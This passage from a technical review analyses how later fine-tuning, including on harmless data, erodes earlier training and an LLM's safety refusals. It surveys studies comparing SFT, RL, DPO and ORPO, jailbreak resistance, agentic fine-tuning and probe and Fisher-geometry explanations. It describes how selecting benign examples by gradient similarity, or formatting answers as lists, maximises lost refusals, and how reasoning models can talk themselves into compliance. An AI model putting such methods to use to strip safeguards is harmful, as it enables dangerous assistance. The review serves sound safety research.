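1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO and SimPO like SFT, so the difference came from on-policy data rather than negative examples. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each response with an average. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points on that test but lost 38.5 on others. GRPO gained 14.6 and REINFORCE 8.6, and neither lost points on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

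These results are surprising given the usual labels, which suggest that "mass-covering" SFT should keep some probability on old behaviour and "zero-forcing" reinforcement learning should abandon it. Chen and colleagues simulated both with bell curves, using one region for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less, as the labels suggest. At the same performance on the new task, it lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old region, while reinforcement learning lost 0.70. With two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one and left the other almost unchanged, whereas SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. But when the researchers placed the new target further away, reinforcement learning forgot too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for mixtures, in which the pressure to change an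 already correct old component is exponentially small if the components are well separated. The proof uses a target that includes the old component at its proper weight, but a new-task reward doesn't provide such a target for prompts outside its data.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. In an early version, they argued that the variance of the reward scales down harmful updates. In the June 2026 revision, they instead emphasise selective learning, in which reinforcement learning concentrates on prompts that the model can already sometimes answer. If all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong, their rewards all equal the group's average and the group produces no reward signal. At a success rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time. SFT trains on demonstrations even when they are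 far beyond the model's ability.

The four-way comparison doesn't rule this out, because 1–0 Reinforce also learns nothing from a prompt on which every sample fails. But the Self-SFT baseline in Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that selecting prompts isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Self-SFT samples five responses per prompt from the starting model and trains on the correct ones, which selects for prompts within the model's ability. The models still forgot heavily. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, against 0.3 after GRPO.

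Self-SFT also poses a problem for the projection theory. Its responses are sampled from the filtered starting model, which is the nearest perfectly accurate policy, but the trained model ended at a divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. A handful of samples per prompt represents a distribution over long responses poorly, and fitting them closely can move the model well past the policy it was meant to match. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or nothing, with accuracy comparable to or higher than that of ordinary SFT. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused little forgetting. Training data apparently have to follow the model as it changes, though they can be slightly out of date.

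Training on demonstrations can cause forgetting even when every demonstrated answer is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classification model that learning a demonstrator's style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy for solving a problem, while training on demonstrations strengthens only the strategies they contain. Forgetting also depends on which model produced the demonstrations. Those from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. That second Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-learning models on one science test.

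### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Lai and colleagues trained a model that handles images and text on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. However, the comparison doesn't control for how much each method learned. GRPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and reached only 41.3% on a medical task late in the sequence, where SFT reached 62.2%. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the final average, but it made training unstable enough to need restarts, and in one test format accuracy on a benchmark for hallucinated objects fell from 86.6% to 74.2%.

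Many of these tasks are years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used five newer and harder tasks, including navigation and financial charts. The table compares a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy just after training on each task with its average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

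| Method | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

The two reinforcement-learning methods lost 11 and 14 points, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lost 22. GRPO ended at 15.3% on navigation, below the 20.8% the model scored before any training. Across three model sizes, adding the usual KL penalty consistently reduced learning but did not consistently improve final accuracy.

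Like Fernando and colleagues, Luo and colleagues object that this penalty covers only the current task's prompts. They prove that the loss of average reward on an earlier task is at most

B √(HK/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length in tokens and K the average divergence per token, D(old‖new), on that task's prompts. The bound is loose. With B = 1 and H = 500, guaranteeing a loss of at most five points would require K to be no more than 0.00001. But it does apply to the prompts on which the earlier constraint has to hold.

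The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* don't measure refusals. Chen and colleagues include two safety datasets among their tests of forgetting, but their main results average these with other tasks, so they don't show how refusals changed. Even a KL divergence averaged over all kinds of prompt could miss a serious loss of refusals. If a stage lowers refusals of dangerous requests from 99% to 50%, D(p‖q) on those requests is 0.64, but if they make up one prompt in a thousand, they add only 0.0006 to the average. On-policy training also doesn't protect refusals when the reward favours compliance, because the nearest policy with full reward never refuses the rewarded prompts.

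### Mixing demonstrations with preference training

Developers usually run SFT before reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does in every layer, and suggests that SFT would overwrite the gains from reinforcement learning if it came second. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning would overwrite what the model learned from SFT if it made the larger changes. However, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the ParityMNIST results, which casts some doubt on this explanation.

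Fernando and colleagues prove that DPO followed by SFT can do worse than joint training. Their proof covers two stages with fixed datasets, so neither stage trains on responses the model generates as it learns. An example with a single parameter shared by both stages shows how the gap can arise. Let w be the log-odds of refusing, and suppose the preference data favour refusal while the SFT data contain only compliant answers to similar prompts. With β = 1 and a reference model at w = 0, the DPO loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) and the SFT loss is ln(1 + e^w). Their average is lowest at w = 0, where it is 0.69. If the SFT stage ends at w = −4, the SFT loss is 0.02 but the DPO loss is 4.02, for an average of 2.02.

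Fernando and colleagues propose ALRIGHT, which avoids this without the extra memory needed to compute both losses at every step. Each time, it takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise, so the average update is the same as for the weighted sum. In the one-parameter example with λ = ½, the steps pull w towards zero from both sides. The researchers prove that ALRIGHT converges to the trade-off that λ specifies. A variant, MAXRIGHT, chooses between the objectives adaptively instead of at random.

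In tests on Llama 3 8B, the interleaved methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU and by up to 31% in win rate on the preference data, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. They added little computation. Both methods need the preference data and the demonstrations at the same time, so customers who add a stage to a released model usually can't use them.

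## Safety losses after later training on harmless data

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can lower its refusal rates, sometimes by tens of percentage points. This would not happen in the idealised theory, where each prompt has its own distribution and fine-tuning on mathematics problems leaves answers to dangerous requests unchanged. The losses vary widely with the model and the data. Some are smaller than they look, because a garbled answer or a newly acquired skill can be scored as lost safety on a benchmark.

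### Why separate prompts predict no change

Suppose each prompt has its own logits, one for each response. Each term in the SFT loss depends only on the logits of one training example's prompt. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to the logits of prompts outside the training data, and training leaves them unchanged. Projection has the same effect. If a requirement concerns only mathematics problems, the nearest policy that meets it is identical to the starting policy on every other prompt.

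In a neural network, one small training step of size η on an example (x, y) changes the log-probability of refusing a dangerous request x′ by approximately

η ∇ log q(y|x) · ∇ log q(refusal|x′)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the shared weights. With separate logits, the two gradients have no nonzero entries in common, so the product is zero. In a network it can be positive or negative, depending on the geometry of the model's parameters.

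A developer could miss the damage. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, and its log-odds of refusing are the sum of a part specific to the prompt and a part that all prompts share. If training on harmless questions lowers the shared part by 3, refusals of harmless questions fall from 1% to 0.05%, which looks like a slight improvement, but refusals of dangerous requests fall from 99% to 83%.

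### The first measurements

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models on commonly used datasets, with one pass through each. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Before and after training, the researchers sent the models 330 requests that broke Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies, using the same system prompt both times. GPT-4 scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

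| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A response needed harmful content to score 5, so these increases probably reflect lost refusals more than changes in wording. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the losses worse, but more passes through the data did not always do so. The losses were also uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. (Training on deliberately harmful examples removes refusals much faster, but those examples oppose the constraint directly.)

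Qi and colleagues suggested that the safety loss might come from forgetting the earlier safety training or from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not test which was responsible.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

The product of gradients suggests a way to find the most damaging examples. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) scored each harmless example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers, minus how closely it matched those of refusals. It used only the first ten tokens of each response, which often determine whether a model refuses. The paper also tried a simpler method that compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token. It then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given no harmful answers to 520 test requests, on 100 examples at a time.

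| 100 examples from Alpaca | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% |
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Random mathematics | 56.3% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% |
| Hidden states most similar to harmful examples | 71.0% |

The comparison with answers rewritten as lists is the most informative, because the questions stayed the same and the answers changed mainly in format, such as starting with "1." He et al. suggest that training on such data may shift the opening of a response from an apology to a first step. If so, the shared part of the refusal decision lies partly in how the model starts its answers.

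Fine-tuning on mathematics has done much less damage to safety in some newer experiments. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained with LoRA for the same 200 steps on 1,600 examples, with three random seeds for each combination of model and data. Across the seven models in the main experiment, Alpaca and Dolly each raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points, and a set of programming instructions raised it by 15. Grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

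He et al. had found 41% harmful answers after training Llama 2 on 100 random GSM8K examples, though with a standard deviation of 17.5 points between runs. They used an older model and made five passes over a very small dataset, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A ranking of datasets by how much they weaken safety may therefore not hold for another model or training recipe.

The size of the safety loss also depends on the starting model. In the LoRA runs by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Training all the weights of the Llama model on the three instruction datasets raised its compliance to between 54% and 84%.

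In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, using either the datasets' answers or the model's own. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less than training on the datasets' answers. After one pass over its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, but further passes left it slightly less safe than before fine-tuning.

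Theory explains much of this difference. If the answers come from the model's own probabilities, the average gradient at the first step is

Σ q(y|x) ∇ log q(y|x) = ∇ Σ q(y|x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, the first step has no effect on anything, including refusals. Later steps do have an effect, since the model is now fitting a fixed and finite sample.

### Garbled answers and unreliable judges

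A model trained to answer only "A", "B", "C" or "D" may respond the same way to a request for help with a crime, which is useless but not dangerous. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in models trained on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of the single-character replies unsafe. These labels reflect a change in answer format and an error by the classifier.

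The study covered four small models, five datasets and four LoRA configurations, with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, it was close to its starting level in both eight-billion-parameter models. Task accuracy was usually highest at that point, so a developer choosing by accuracy would tend to pick a later version. Stopping after one pass would have shown a larger safety loss.

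Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in their two models, where harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high. But they measured whether a response fulfilled the request, while Llama Guard judges whether its content is harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to models trained on Alpaca, which were less likely to give garbled answers, and the two kinds still led to different conclusions. A model can fulfil an objectionable request with fairly innocuous text. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, the average toxicity of their Llama model's responses to hate-speech requests changed little, even though the model fulfilled more requests overall.

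Keyword counts overstate the loss for a similar reason. He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the Alpaca examples with the most similar hidden states. Afterwards, 94.6% of its responses in their test contained no standard refusal phrase, but GPT-3.5 gave the top harmfulness score to only 71.0% of responses. The others might have been vague, repetitive, or cautious without using a standard refusal phrase.

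Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model on Dolly with five random seeds, and in the most extreme case the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Researchers who run each method only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a method.

The losses remain after allowing for these problems. Cao and colleagues had two judge models sort every answer into refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text, so garbled answers didn't count as compliance. For the LoRA models, the judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. By this stricter measure, 84 of the 138 models became at least ten points more compliant with harmful requests after fine-tuning.

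### Changing the objective on the same data

Most of these experiments used ordinary SFT. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared it with five alternatives, keeping the tasks, the LoRA settings and the number of training tokens the same:

- DPO.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a comparison of preferred and rejected answers to the SFT loss.
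- SFT with a KL penalty.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which marks each prompt with a control token such as "safe".
- Inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.

The main safety test used five jailbreaks, which reword a harmful request to get around refusals. It therefore measured how well a model resists manipulation, which can weaken even if the model still refuses harmful requests that are stated directly.

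The six objectives gave similar results with up to 50,000 training tokens but diverged at 200,000 to 400,000. On a jailbreak that asks the model to play an AI without rules, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became most vulnerable after SFT or DPO on GSM8K and least vulnerable after ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was similar, at 9.3%, but the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

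Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ORPO and the KL penalty both substantially limit the damage, but their averages support this only for ORPO, and only on GSM8K. Across all five jailbreaks and all training lengths on that dataset, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after SFT and 11.5% after training with the KL penalty, the highest figure of the six. On the other three datasets, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of almost two points. Averaging over training lengths could hide a difference that appears late, but it doesn't explain why the KL penalty did worse than SFT on GSM8K. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. The paper's formula also subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift. This may be a misprint, since the text describes a penalty.

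The DPO and ORPO data also contained safety information that the SFT data didn't, because both objectives need rejected answers and the researchers included unsafe ones. This could explain some of ORPO's advantage, but DPO's data contained the same kind of information and DPO was still among the most vulnerable to the role-playing jailbreak.

A separate test used questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting became more likely to choose answers that fit these traits. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no measurable change. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly held steady, which suggests that the shift in persona was fairly specific. The KL penalty seems to have stabilised the model's persona without making it more resistant to jailbreaks on average. Inoculation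 prompting limited vulnerability to jailbreaks in some comparisons but did not stabilise the persona, so a developer would need to test persona and jailbreak resistance separately.

### When a model learns to act

Training a model to use websites or run code can make it more dangerous even if it refuses as often as before, because it gets better at carrying out harmful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how often models completed harmful tasks separately from how often they refused them. They fine-tuned three open models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and of coding, and two closed models on coding alone.

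| Model | Harmful tasks | Completed, before → after | Refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
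| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Hahm and colleagues describe the results as a consistent trade-off between capability and safety, with harmful completions rising and refusals falling. But on the web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training. Qwen's harmful completions still rose fourfold, entirely because it became better at the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, completing 65% of them after training, up from 15% before.

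Llama's harmful completions rose both because it refused less often and because it became better at the tasks it didn't refuse. It completed 35% of the web tasks it didn't refuse before training and 67% after. If the tasks it used to refuse were no harder than the rest, its harmful completions would have risen from 24% to about 46% even with no change in its refusal rate. That rise of about 22 points is more than half of the actual 38-point increase.

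Tests of chat behaviour may predict little about how a model will behave as an agent. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several models trained for agent tasks, including one trained on the tool-use dataset ToolACE, had similar losses on general safety benchmarks and no loss of general knowledge, but differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. The results also depend on the training method, since Plaut found that agents trained with DPO mostly kept their earlier safety gains.

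### Erased or only masked

When the refusal rate falls below the required level, the constraint no longer holds, even if the network retains some of what it learned in the safety stage. If later training has only masked that learning, a small amount of further training may be enough to restore the constraint, but if it has erased the learning, the developer has to teach it again.

An experiment on facts gives the clearest example of masking. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other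 half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from those first 150 steps, and 96% for a copy from the end of the new training. The retraining data contained little that could have revealed the answers to the tested questions, so the model must have kept the facts.

Refusals also return quickly. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retrained fine-tuned models for ten passes on a single example, in which the user asks how to bypass security checks and the model declines. The table shows how often models complied with malicious instructions before training on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, after that training, and after this retraining.

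| Model | Original | After Samsum | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The repair barely reduced summarising ability. But all three models ended with lower compliance than they had originally, so the example did more than uncover the old behaviour. Refusal, unlike an invented birthday, is a general habit that one example can demonstrate. To test fairly whether the old behaviour had only been masked, researchers would need to give the same example to a model that had never had safety training and compare how quickly the two learned. Without that comparison, fast recovery could mean that refusing is easy to teach. The researchers' checks on general knowledge and conversation also might not detect new refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

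Hahm and colleagues forced their fine-tuned Llama agent to begin every response with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The model could still refuse, but it did not limit its refusals to harmful tasks.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the probes to the fine-tuned versions without refitting them. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

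The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. In models with weakened refusals, the probes at that position retained a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. This change is less uniform than a single shared shift in log-odds, but it also keeps the ranking of requests mostly intact while moving many of them across the old threshold.

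Some information does seem to disappear at that second position. New probes, fitted separately to each fine-tuned model, recovered 67% of the original separation in the models with weakened refusals, so rearrangement explains only part of the loss. The result for the request itself was also weaker on harmful and harmless requests from other sources, where the original probes retained a median of 84%. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

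Cao and colleagues note that pretrained models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. The surviving distinction may therefore come from pretraining, which is a further difficulty in calling this a masked constraint. Safety training adds a link from recognising harm to refusing, and later training appears to weaken that link. The results rule out a complete loss of the ability to recognise harm, but they don't show how much of the link survives in the weights.

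The results may also differ for models that reason before answering, which Cao and colleagues exclude from their claims about behaviour. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless reasoning training, such models can produce reasoning that leads them to comply with requests they should refuse. They become more compliant in general, and their estimate of how harmful a request is can also fall as they reason. A probe at the end of the request would miss that fall because it takes its reading before the reasoning begins. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely corrected the behaviour and preserved the models' reasoning ability.

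## Explanations from the geometry of the model's parameters

Training on harmless questions can weaken refusals because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Shared weights don't explain how much refusals will weaken, or why one harmless dataset does much more damage than another. Some researchers look for the answer in the geometry of the parameters, meaning how strongly the policy responds to small weight changes in different directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most ambitious account. It argues that the path of fine-tuning bends towards the weights that refusals depend on, even if it starts in a harmless direction. The idea is plausible, but the paper's proof has a gap and its experiments don't measure the bending.

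### How training on one prompt affects another

A small training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another according to the inner product of the two prompts' gradients. The training prompt's gradient grows with the model's error on that prompt. If a model already answers 99% of harmless questions, training it to answer them weakens refusal only slightly. But fine-tuning also teaches wording and format, where the model's errors can be much larger, and correcting them changes weights that also affect its responses to dangerous requests.

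*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a version for responses of many tokens, in which a kernel holds these inner products. The formula also contains the factor S(1 − S), where S is the probability of a safe response. This factor is 0.25 when S is 50% but only 0.01 when S is 99%, so a small change in the log-odds barely affects the refusal rate when refusals are nearly certain. If the refusal rate starts at 99% and its log-odds fall one unit at a time, the rate drops to 97%, 93%, 83%, 64% and then 40%. The first two units lower the rate by 6 points and the next three by 53, so a steady fall in the log-odds can look like a sudden collapse in refusals.

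### The Fisher approximation

Let Δθ be the change that a later stage makes to the weights, and let p and q be the policies before and after it. The average of D(p‖q) over the earlier stage's prompts measures how much of the earlier behaviour the model has lost. For a small change,

log q(y|x) ≈ log p(y|x) + Δθᵀ ∇log p(y|x) + ½ Δθᵀ [∇²log p(y|x)] Δθ

The divergence is the average of log p − log q under p. The term with the first derivative averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The second derivative equals ∇²p/p − (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ, and ∇²p/p averages to zero for the same reason. This leaves

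loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, with F = average of (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over the earlier prompts and the model's own responses to them. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) gives the same expression for D(q‖p), since the two directions of KL divergence agree up to second order.

If a single weight sets the log-odds of refusal, the Fisher information is F = s(1 − s), where s is the probability of refusal. At 90% refusals, F is 0.09. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 gives an estimated loss of 0.011, close to the true value of 0.013. Lowering them by 3 cuts refusals to 31%, and the estimate of 0.41 is about half the true loss of 0.77. The formula is therefore reliable for small changes but not for a collapse of refusals. In the ParityMNIST experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, Fisher-weighted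 weight change was also a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence on the new task.

Springer and colleagues define the loss slightly differently, as a fall in the log-probability of ideal responses. To equate this with KL divergence, they assume that the starting model exactly matches the ideal distribution. If it doesn't, a later stage could improve the behaviour or damage it.

### Why random changes would do little damage

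Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and its refusals depend on 1,000 directions in that space. A random direction has, on average, 1,000/8,000,000,000 of its squared length in the sensitive subspace, or one part in 8 million. If F has the same eigenvalue λ in every sensitive direction and zero elsewhere, a step of length η aimed into the subspace costs ½η²λ, while a random one costs 8 million times less on average. For any F, the expected loss from a random step is

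η² × (sum of F's eigenvalues) / (2n)

where n is the number of weights. This follows from symmetry, since a random unit vector has an average squared component of 1/n along every axis.

Gradients depend on the features that prompts share and on the model's errors, and training repeats similar steps many times. Updates therefore don't point in random directions, which undermines the prediction that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should almost never weaken refusals. The large differences between harmless datasets also suggest that the direction of the update matters. Springer and colleagues cite a finding that changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect, as further evidence against treating updates as random. That finding shows that a small set of weights matters a great deal, but not that ordinary training changes them.

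### How a path can bend

Springer and colleagues propose three conditions under which training that starts out harmless will damage an earlier behaviour. They call them the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of F's curvature lies in a few directions, so only movement in those directions causes much loss.
- Initial orthogonality: the gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in those directions at the start.
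- Curvature coupling: as training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards those directions.

To see how the turning works, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and treat training as continuous movement with velocity −g. The velocity changes as the weights move, which gives an acceleration of (∇g)g, where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. After time t,

Δθ = −t g + ½ t² (∇g)g + terms of order t³

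If g has no component in the sensitive subspace, movement into it starts with the t² term. The coupling condition requires F^½ P(∇g)g to have length at least γ, where P is the projection onto the sensitive subspace and γ is positive. The Fisher-weighted displacement is then at least about γt²/2. The Fisher formula therefore gives a loss of at least about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time would multiply the early loss by 16.

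A model with two weights shows the effect. Let u be a weight that helps with the new task, and let the log-odds of refusing dangerous requests be ln 9 + v. Both weights start at zero, so the model refuses 90% of the time. The fine-tuning loss is

L = −u(1 − v)

Raising u lowers the loss, and does so faster when v is low. At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first small step changes only u. Once u is positive, lowering v also reduces the loss, so training lowers v. The exact path is u = sinh t and v = 1 − cosh t, so v is about −t²/2 for small t.

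| Time t | u | v | Refusals | Actual loss D(p‖q) | γ²t⁴/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.13 | 88.8% | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 1.18 | −0.54 | 83.9% | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 3.63 | −2.76 | 36.2% | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The refusal rate initially falls in proportion to t², so anyone testing the theory with refusal rates should look for a quadratic curve. The fourth power applies to KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in log-odds.

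### A gap in the proof

The three conditions don't guarantee the t⁴ loss. The Fisher approximation has an error of order ‖Δθ‖³, which is of order t³ because the weights initially move at a steady speed. For small t, this error is larger than t⁴, so the proof's lower bound can be negative.

A small change to the example shows that this matters. If the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the log-odds of refusal become ln 9 + v + ½(u² − v²), the policy starts with the same gradients and Fisher matrix as before, so all three conditions hold with the same γ. Training also follows the same path. Along that path, the growth of u offsets the fall in v, so v + ½(u² − v²) stays at zero and the refusal rate stays at 90%. Such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks, but the example refutes the general claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under these conditions.

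The sensitive subspace can also rotate as the weights change. An appendix to the paper accounts for this by subtracting another t² term from the drift, so the bound holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. There is some evidence that the Fisher matrix changes substantially during fine-tuning. In a small image-segmentation model, Rostami and colleagues found that the distribution of the matrix's values kept shifting, with average drift 11 times as large in some layers as in others.

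### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues ran their tests on two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated F separately for each weight matrix, using gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, which the researchers take to confirm low-rank sensitivity. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the method guarantees a low rank and only the decay within those 100 is informative.

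*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared curvature on 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science. Curvature was therefore concentrated in both cases, and more so for safety, though this could partly reflect the data, since refusals tend to use similar wording.

To test whether geometry predicts damage, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ after the random projection. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

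| Training data | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Samsum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
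| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When training changed all the weights, the overlap score was much higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful examples than for the first three datasets. But it didn't clearly distinguish the gradient-selected Alpaca examples from harmless data, even though training on those examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of Alpaca's content might explain this. The score also appears to understate GSM8K's effect on Qwen, whose harmfulness rating was 3.42, not far below the ratings for the bad-advice datasets.

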